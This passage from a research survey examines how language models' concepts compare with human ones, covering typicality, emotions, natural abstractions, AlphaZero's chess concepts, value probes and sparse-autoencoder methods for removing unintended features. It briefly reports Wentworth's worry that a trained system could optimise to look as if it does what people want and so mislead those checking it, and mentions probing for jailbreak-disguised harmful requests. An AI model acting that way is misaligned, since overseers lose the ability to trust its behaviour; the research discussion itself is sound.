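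The researchers used the ratings to estimate which parts of the speaker's brain activity reflected meaning, and used those parts to predict the listeners' activity. The models' ratings worked about as well as people's. But when Hong and colleagues used RSA to compare how the ten dimensions related to one another in the resulting brain patterns, the models differed from people, most of all on animacy. More capable models were generally closer to people, except on emotion, where the overlap was low for every model and didn't improve.

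The study averaged its 20 human raters' scores into one set. It had no second group of raters to show how much two groups of people differ on the same measure, so it's unclear how large the models' differences from people are by comparison.

### Good categories, poor typicality

The toy example with the dog, the wolf and the chair is a reason to look separately at broad categories and at the details within them. Shani and colleagues did this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, another test of internal representations, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), they found that clusters of model representations broadly matched human categories, but the representations only weakly reflected which members people consider typical.

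Part of the failure on typicality may come from how the researchers measured it. They ranked the members of a category by the cosine similarity between each member's representation and that of the category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared this ranking with people's. This assumes that typical members lie close to the name. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that "vehicle" shared fewer expert neurons with "motorcycle" and "bicycle" than those two shared with each other, probably because people use the general word in different contexts. Similarly, the representation of "robin" could be close to the centre of the representations of birds but no closer than that of "penguin" to the representation of the word "bird".

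Bolik and colleagues asked whether SAE latents would give a more human-like picture, since researchers often describe latents as the interpretable parts of an activation. They repeated the experiment, mainly on Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. Instead of the cosine, they used the overlap between the sets of latents active on each word:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If "robin" activates four latents and "penguin" activates four, and they share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

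The overlap between active latents did slightly worse than cosine similarity at recovering human categories. Its correlation with human typicality was around zero for most categories. It matched the model's cosine similarities more closely than it matched people's judgements. One possible reason is that the overlap counts every active latent equally, while cosine similarity gives more weight to strong ones.

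A second experiment tested how the sets change with meaning. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents for the colour and keep the ones for "shovel". The researchers added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and counted which of the noun's original latents were no longer active on the noun:

$$\text{lost share} = \frac{|A_{\text{shovel}} \setminus A_{\text{yellow shovel}}|}{|A_{\text{shovel}}|}$$

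Researchers found a substantial mismatch between changes in the set of active features and people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. In a toy model with known features, however, large enough sparse autoencoders behaved as expected.

Absorption could explain some of this, just as a latent for "snake" can switch off the one for "starts with S". SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active can't pass at all because, as Bolik and colleagues point out, each new latent pushes out an old one. The model's activation at the word "shovel" may also change because what comes next can depend on the adjectives, even if the object is the same. Whatever the cause, the whole set of latents wouldn't behave like a human concept even if every latent were labeled correctly.

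### What comes to mind for abstract words

People don't learn a word like "justice" by looking at examples, so abstract words are a good test of what else a concept draws on. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the instructions from two earlier experiments with people. This part of the study tested the models' behaviour by having them list properties, situations or associations for each word.

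Another language model then sorted the answers into categories. In the first experiment, these were sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and verbal associations. The researchers calculated the share of answers in each category for every word, then correlated these shares with people's across words. To score well, a model's answers have to include feelings for the same words as people's answers do, not just equally often overall.

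In a third experiment, the models rated nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality.

| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the listing experiments, the models produced more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. Their responses resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Larger models did no better at listing, but they did do better in the rating experiment. So the models contain much of the relevant information, but they don't use it as people do when the prompt doesn't specify which dimension to consider.

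Translation could have lowered the models' scores in the first experiment, because the human data came from a study of German words and the models saw English translations. This can't explain the whole gap, because the second experiment didn't depend on those translations and gave nearly the same result. Errors in sorting the answers don't explain it either, since the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

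Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two Gemma 3 models for related SAE latents. For most dimensions, the best latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. They chose each latent for its high correlation, but the best of 10,000 unrelated latents would reach only about 0.15 on 751 nouns, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Steering with the best social latent raised the share of social properties by 14.7%, while steering with the best latent for magnitude (space, time and quantity) raised the share of verbal associations by only 1.7%. Some of the latents were also active on words outside their dimension, so labels like "social" and "sensory" are at best approximate. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

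### Emotions with sharper boundaries

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), which also tests only behaviour, compares what people and models mean by words such as "guilt". The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked 72 people in the United States and eight language models to imagine being in each scenario and rate it on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The ratings place each scenario at a point in a 17-dimensional space, where the scenarios for each emotion form a cloud of points.

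The models' clouds of ratings were smaller and further apart than people's. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 for people and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models, where 1 is perfect. The models also agreed with one another more closely than random groups of people did.

When asked directly which scales separate two emotions, the models gave answers that partly matched their own ratings, with a correlation of up to 0.55, compared with 0.06 for people. By this measure, people know very little about what distinguishes their own emotion concepts, so greater consistency does not always mean a concept is more human-like.

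The human clouds may look wider than any one person's would. Each point averages about 3.7 ratings, and different people rated different scenarios, so the clouds include disagreements between people as well as variation within one person's concept of guilt. The reliability of these averages was 0.44, so more than half of their variation was disagreement or noise. *Too Categorical to be Human* reports that its results hold after controlling for sampling noise. That makes it more likely that people as a group vary more than a model does, but it doesn't show that each person's own concepts are equally blurred.

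### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If a person can define a haiku correctly, we usually assume that she can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference is safe to make about people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define them incorrectly and make the same mistake when judging examples.

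To make this precise, let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone accepts $x$ as a correct statement or example of the concept and 0 otherwise, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every way $f$ that a person might interpret the concept,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person does, so it can answer every question in $S$ correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. A proxy can pass a transfer test in a similar way.

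"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate, which is the share of errors on other tasks when the definition was right, was 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing them. The rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something is an example, but the researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that random guessing would score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of these decisions wrong.

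In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Researchers measured such contradictions by having models produce examples and non-examples of concepts, then judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its own output 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini.

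Mancoridis and colleagues show some mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but the study's main omission is that they didn't give people the same tasks. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a forum post. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the reported rates may also be out of date.

The study measured only behaviour, but its results have a plausible explanation in terms of features. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model, the model changed its answer about which language a passage was in but still continued the passage in Spanish. A model could likewise use one feature to define a rhyme scheme and others to write a poem. The label "rhyme" might then fit the first feature quite well, but we would still know little about how the model writes.

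### Is the cause the text or the measurement?

Colour and texture are the clearest candidates for what models miss by learning from text. Xu and colleagues compare the gaps to research on people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. Brain data are consistent with this, since a representation built from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity in early visual areas than the Llama activations did.

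The odd-one-out task exaggerates this gap, however, because people saw photographs while the model had only descriptions. If a photograph shows a red mug, people can group it with a strawberry, but a description of mugs in general won't mention red. The rating experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues is fairer because both sides saw only words, and the Gemma models' ratings on sensory dimensions were still far below the human ceiling. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), who found that models matched people's ratings less well on sensory and motor dimensions than on others.

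Training on text explains the listing experiments less fully. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that predicting words from other words leads to too many verbal associations. But the models' good ratings show that they had learned a lot from text about which words involve emotions or social life. Fine-tuning could also contribute, since a chatbot trained to give orderly answers may treat a request for associations as a request for a definition. Comparing pretrained models with the chatbots made from them would help separate the two causes.

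*Too Categorical to be Human* made this kind of comparison with Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from different stages of training. After pretraining, scenarios for the same emotion were already more alike than they are for people, but the emotions themselves were less separate. They moved apart mostly during a later stage of training on texts with a lot of reasoning. Learning from ordinary text may therefore explain the lack of variety within each emotion, but not the sharp boundaries between them.

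Of the differences between models' concepts and people's, the one in typicality is the most likely to shrink with a better measure. A researcher could measure distance to the average of many birds instead of to the word "bird", and use descriptions so that "robin" can't also be a person's name. If robins were then close to the average and penguins far from it, the model would already have ordered birds as people do, and the earlier measure would have missed it.

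## Would any capable learner arrive at human concepts?

Language models may group animals roughly as people do because the world makes that grouping useful, or because they learned from text written by people who already grouped animals that way. If the first explanation is right, we should expect human-like concepts even in future models trained on very different data, but if the second is right, the match may not extend beyond models trained on human text.

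The best-known argument that the structure of the world leads learners to the same concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Discussions of it often conflate three claims: that capable models learn the same concepts as one another, that these match human concepts, and that human values are among them. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

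### What stays relevant far away

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) compares a simulation of every molecule in a forest with a neural network trained for prediction. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". The neural network often does have such a part, such as a neuron or a direction. Wentworth's explanation is that an abstraction keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A tree's height makes a predictable difference to a distant observer, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because noise in the air between them wipes out the signal.

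The distance can be conceptual or causal as well as physical, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers. In its example, describing a wheel atom by atom would take more than $10^{26}$ numbers, but a handful of numbers for properties such as its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it interacts with other things.

To put this more formally, let $X$ be the complete state of the tree and let $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ be things far away from it. A summary $S(X)$ keeps what matters if

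$$P(Y_j \mid X) \approx P(Y_j \mid S(X)) \quad \text{for every } Y_j$$

The abstraction is natural if roughly the same summary works no matter what we count as far away. Suppose one person wants to predict a tree's shadow and another wants to know whether the tree would hit her house if it fell. Both need the tree's height but not the pattern of its bark. Real learners have limited capacity and can't keep all of $X$, so they gain by storing $S(X)$ instead. This is the strongest reason to expect different networks to form similar concepts, because it doesn't depend on their design or on who wrote their training data.

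Even if the hypothesis is true, two models can have different features. They may need different information, just as someone who cares only about a tree's shadow can ignore its species. Two models can also store the same information on different scales. If one stores a tree's height in metres and the other stores the logarithm of that height, the stored values rank trees in the same order, but the gaps between the values differ.

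Under the hypothesis, the concepts a learner forms also depend on its experience. Wentworth accepts that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but he expects them to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a missing concept to missing experience. According to AISafety.info, the hypothesis also doesn't yet have a good technical definition.

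### Do models agree with one another?

An earlier section described how researchers translated a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly whether features agree across models. They ran the same texts through two models and paired each SAE latent in one with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired latents' directions were arranged similarly in the two models.

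The similarity between the feature directions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B depended on the measure. For the models' middle layers, the score was 0.70 on a measure that first finds the linear transformations that best align the two sets of directions, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. On RSA, which compares the distances between directions, the score was only 0.195, although random pairings scored close to zero.

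These scores describe a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents matched the same one. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. The models also had to split text into the same tokens, and most pairs came from closely related models. The study is good evidence that related models share some features, but the scores don't cover most of their latents.

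The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is much bolder. It holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ pictures that a vision model places nearest to its picture, $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the share of neighbours in common:

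$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

They used $k = 10$ and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. They also reported a similar trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can produce much of the global trend. Two unrelated sets of activations get a CKA score well above zero when there are few items and many numbers per activation, and wider models have more numbers per activation. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

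To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceeded and computed

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if $\tau$ is 0.30. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. However, the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. This would also fit the example of two models that store height on different scales.

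But in a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may be there only because nothing more similar is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original items but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more items available, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the models' neighbours can differ even when both are sensible.

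When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Two models of the same kind also continued to agree in larger collections, so the fall in agreement isn't a general effect of collection size. Agreement rose as language models improved, but levelled off for recent ones.

An ordinary caption doesn't mention a car's pose, so a language model can't take pose into account, but richer captions didn't produce detailed agreement between text and image models either. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories, which are also what language models share most clearly with people.

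### Agreement from a shared source

Agreement between language models is weak evidence about the world if they learned from the same text. Suppose that $t$ is how similar two things are according to the text, and that each model learns this with some independent error of the same size:

$$a = t + e_a, \qquad b = t + e_b$$

Across many pairs of things, the correlation between the two models is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(t) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

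If the variance of the errors is a ninth of the variance of $t$, the correlation is 0.9. The formula doesn't include how similar the things really are. If the text came from a period when most authors classed whales as fish, both models would put whales near cod, agreeing with each other and with those authors.

People class dogs with wolves partly because the two really are alike, and a model can pick up that fact from text. But we can't tell from the agreement between models how much of it comes from the world and how much from the habits of the people who wrote the text.

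Comparing language models with vision models only partly tests whether any capable learner would arrive at human concepts, because people also shape the data vision models learn from. Some vision models, such as CLIP, learned from pictures with captions. Others, such as DINOv2, learned from pictures alone, but people still chose what to photograph. A cleaner test would use a learner trained without human examples.

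### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from and no reward for human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still accurately read many human chess concepts from the trained network. A second method, which didn't start from human concepts, also found patterns that people could interpret.

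The AlphaZero result is the best evidence here that a task alone can lead a learner to human concepts. As with other probing results, though, AlphaZero may not use everything a probe can detect. Chess is also much smaller than the world that language describes, and people had centuries to find the ideas that work in it.

Agreement may also be limited to part of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may instead drop information once it is no longer useful for choosing a move.

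Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible sequences of moves and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction, using as few of the network's numbers as possible, along which activations were higher for the preferred sequence than for the rejected ones. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for the reverse.)

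They then kept only the directions that were teachable, meaning that another AI system improved faster after seeing example positions, and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, Black's king is exposed and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan takes longer but is the only one that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

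To find out whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers gave four grandmasters puzzles to solve, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles that used the same concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the share they solved as AlphaZero would:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
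| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Judging by the percentages, the fourth player seems to have gone from 6 to 7 puzzles out of 16, a gain of one. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than learning a particular concept. The published version says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

If the concepts are real, they are evidence against the idea that people already have all the useful ones, even in a game they have studied intensively. They are only weak evidence against natural abstractions. Schut and colleagues found that many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles, and strong players seem to have learned some of them from a few examples. That resembles Wentworth's case of people who see snow for the first time. But three of the four players still missed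 more than half of the puzzles after the lesson, so some of AlphaZero's concepts may be beyond them.

### Are human values among the shared concepts?

*Alignment By Default* extends the argument from trees to human values. Human values are a messy product of evolution, but so are trees, and "tree" still seems to be a natural abstraction. Wentworth reasoned that "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple internal representation of human values.

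Having such a representation wouldn't make a model act on it. Developers would still have to train the model on data about what people want, which is only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hopes that if pretraining has already produced a feature for human values, further training will reuse it because that is the easiest way to fit the data.

Whether this works depends on the errors in the data. Suppose human raters approve the wrong answer in 5% of cases. If those errors are random, no feature can predict them on new cases, so a feature for human values does as well as any other. If the raters always prefer the longer answer in those cases, a feature for "what raters approve" can match their ratings every time, which gives it an advantage in training. Wentworth describes a window in which the data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn how people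 produced them, and warns that this window might not exist.

He gave a 10–20% chance that this step would succeed if the representation existed. Multiplying that by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He expected the main failure to be a system optimised to look as if it did what people want. Other proxies have the same problem, but here the model would mislead the people checking it.

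Wentworth has since said that the post explained his view badly. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about the values themselves. Someone who wants to protect a forest cares about the trees and not just about her experience of them, so her value depends on the concept "tree". A model could share that concept and still give no weight to protecting trees. He also said that the 70% referred to the claim about inputs together with the general hypothesis, and raised it to at least 85%, although the original post attached the 70% to values. The clarified claim is easier to believe, but it supports less optimism, because shared inputs don't determine how a model should weigh them.

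A model may also represent human values even if they are not natural in the strong sense. Aliens who had never met us would probably have a concept of a sphere, but not of the human body's exact shape. If they studied us, they would soon need that concept too. Similarly, representing what people value should help a language model predict its training text, since people wrote it. But this agreement would again come from a shared source, so it would tell us little about learners without that source.

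Wentworth doubts that values themselves are natural, mainly because they vary across cultures. If people in different societies have different values, there is little reason to expect every capable learner to reach the same ones. AISafety.info likewise considers any specific conception of values, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, unlikely to be natural, though parts of human values may be. One reply is that cultures may choose from a limited set of concepts. Two societies can both understand obedience and equality but rank them differently. In that case, the concepts could be natural even though no ranking of them is.

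The evidence from language models fits this reply fairly well. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe for each value on abstract descriptions, using GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant each word was to the value. The probes then detected the same values in stories and in the reasoning behind decisions. For example, the curiosity probe should respond to children who spend hours deciphering an old diary, even if the word never appears.

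Steering along the probes' directions changed which events a model judged relevant to a value and which of two actions it chose, but had no significant effect on its judgments of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the descriptions were already clearly relevant or irrelevant, which left little room for change. The researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the tests on events and decisions.

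The study also provides less evidence about people than its subject suggests. GPT-4o supplied the training ratings, and three other language models provided the outside check. The results therefore show that different models' ratings of what counts as "equality" agree with one another, but not that people's ratings would agree with them.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, come closer to comparing models with humans. They used the two axes of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. Models often give neutral answers to direct survey questions, so the researchers turned the questions into everyday dilemmas and measured the probability of each answer. They tried to move three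 open models towards the values of four cultures by steering, by naming a country in the prompt, or both.

Moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other, much as the two are correlated in the human data. This happened with both prompting and steering, so an imprecise steering direction can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have learned how these values correlate across human populations. But a society can be secular and still put security before self-expression, and a model that always moved both values together would misrepresent the people who live there.

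## How can an unintended meaning be found and corrected?

Researchers can find an unintended meaning by listing the features a model uses for a task and examining what each one responds to. If a feature is a proxy, they can remove it from the trained model, block it during fine-tuning, or change the training data so that relying on it leads to errors. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, but most of those experiments used small models or artificial cues.

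### Finding a meaning nobody thought to test for

The shop could train a probe for knitted texture only if someone already suspected that knitted texture mattered. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful when nobody yet knows which concept to look for. A researcher who wants to make a model less sycophantic starts with the concept, but one who asks which properties of a headline predict clicks is trying to find it. She may be familiar with surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks.

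A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations for the headlines, keep the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label is a hypothesis, such as that surprising headlines get more clicks. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and that human raters found them more helpful. The same approach revealed unintended preferences in the human feedback used to train chatbots. When comparing responses, raters often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

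An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used as a detector. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines can still lead the researcher to the right idea. She can then have people mark the surprising headlines and test the correlation without the SAE.

This check can't help with a feature missing from the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs tested on synthetic data with known features recovered only 9% of those features. If "knitted texture" doesn't appear among the shop's latents, that is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

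Simpler methods can also reveal unexpected cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a sparse autoencoder latent that separated human texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset with an AUROC of 0.82, but was active mostly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

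Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar experience in a 2025 report. They learned from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless requests, which came from different collections, also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They thought they could plausibly have found this without an SAE, given more time. The SAE does have the advantage that it can list several cues separately. A probe gives a single direction, which in the shop's case could mix texture with sleeves.

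### When the suspect already has a name

Once researchers suspect a specific unintended meaning, a simple probe usually detects it better than an SAE does. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them.

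On each task, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an extra option. They picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and adding this option slightly lowered average test performance. It also didn't help on average when data was scarce or groups were unbalanced.

Weak baselines can make sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes look better than they are. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

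One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", shows how an SAE probe can fail on new data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The label didn't specify the language.

Smith and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, and probes using about 20 latents fitted it but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on them, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority. The comparison slightly favoured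 the linear probes, though, because the researchers had used the SAE to find and remove formatting differences that might have misled those probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found one exception, in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and the labels often looked wrong. The majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of 1,000 labels, though some of those votes may be wrong, since an earlier check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A likely reason is that logistic regression learns from the labels, including the wrong ones, while an SAE is trained without them.

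*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detecting and steering concepts, using 500 concepts per task and two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, but a 0 on any rating made the whole score 0. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

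In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label the latents. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. The earlier failure therefore seems partly due to how researchers chose and labelled the latents. The result still fits Peng and colleagues' distinction, because a researcher needs to know the concept before collecting labelled examples of it.

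### Removing a feature from a trained classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method for removing features that a classifier shouldn't use. They tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

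The classifier was a linear one built on Pythia-70M. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's answers on the training data.
2. Inspect the important latents and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data.

For the first step, let $m(x)$ be the classifier's error on biography $x$, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The effect of removing latent $i$, which has activity $f_i$, is

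$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\, f_i$$

The approximation on the right avoids running the model again for every latent. Marks and colleagues made it more accurate by averaging the gradient over ten points between the latent's activity and zero. They found 67 latents this way and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

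| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups are the four combinations of gender and profession. In the middle column, 50% means the classifier ignores gender. The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% on female professors and male nurses.

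The researchers labeled each latent by looking at general text that activated it, not at the biographies, and at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. The same method could help with the shop's classifier, because a person who looked up the "sweater" latent in a wide collection of pictures would find blankets and tea cosies.

That second check matters because a label can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who removed latents from an Italy classifier based only on their labels would probably delete the best one.

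Even with good labels, removing irrelevant latents may not solve the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight latents in each of three probes by how relevant their labels were. In two of the probes, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost on those data. The team concluded that the third probe needed all eight latents. A relevant latent can also fail, as the "living room" latent did in French.

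Removing the latents may also leave information about gender in other directions. The SAEs missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect that part latent by latent. Absorption can also leave a general "female" latent inactive on the texts where a more specific latent carries the same information. Any remaining information makes the fourth step of SHIFT risky, because gender still predicts profession perfectly in the training data, so training rewards using any trace of it. In this experiment, agreement with gender fell slightly rather than rising, so there was probably little left to use.

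Removal also seems to have slightly damaged the intended concept. The classifier's accuracy on female professors and male nurses was about 84% after removal and 91% after further training. Using gender would lower accuracy on these two groups, so the further training must have restored or strengthened information about the profession.

### Keeping a feature out of fine-tuning

Instead of removing a feature afterwards, researchers can stop the model from learning to rely on it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They first look for directions that stand for unwanted concepts, using an SAE or principal component analysis, and interpret them by hand. Throughout fine-tuning, they remove these directions from the activations:

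$$h \leftarrow h - U U^{\top} h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concepts. After training, the researchers run the model without the ablation.

The shop example shows why the effect can last. Suppose the classifier's score is $\beta_t t + \beta_s s$, where $t$ is 1 for knitted texture, $s$ is 1 for sleeves, and the correct score $y$ is 1 for a sweater. With squared error, the gradient for the texture weight is

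$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_t}\,(y - \beta_t t - \beta_s s)^2 = -2\,(y - \beta_t t - \beta_s s)\,t$$

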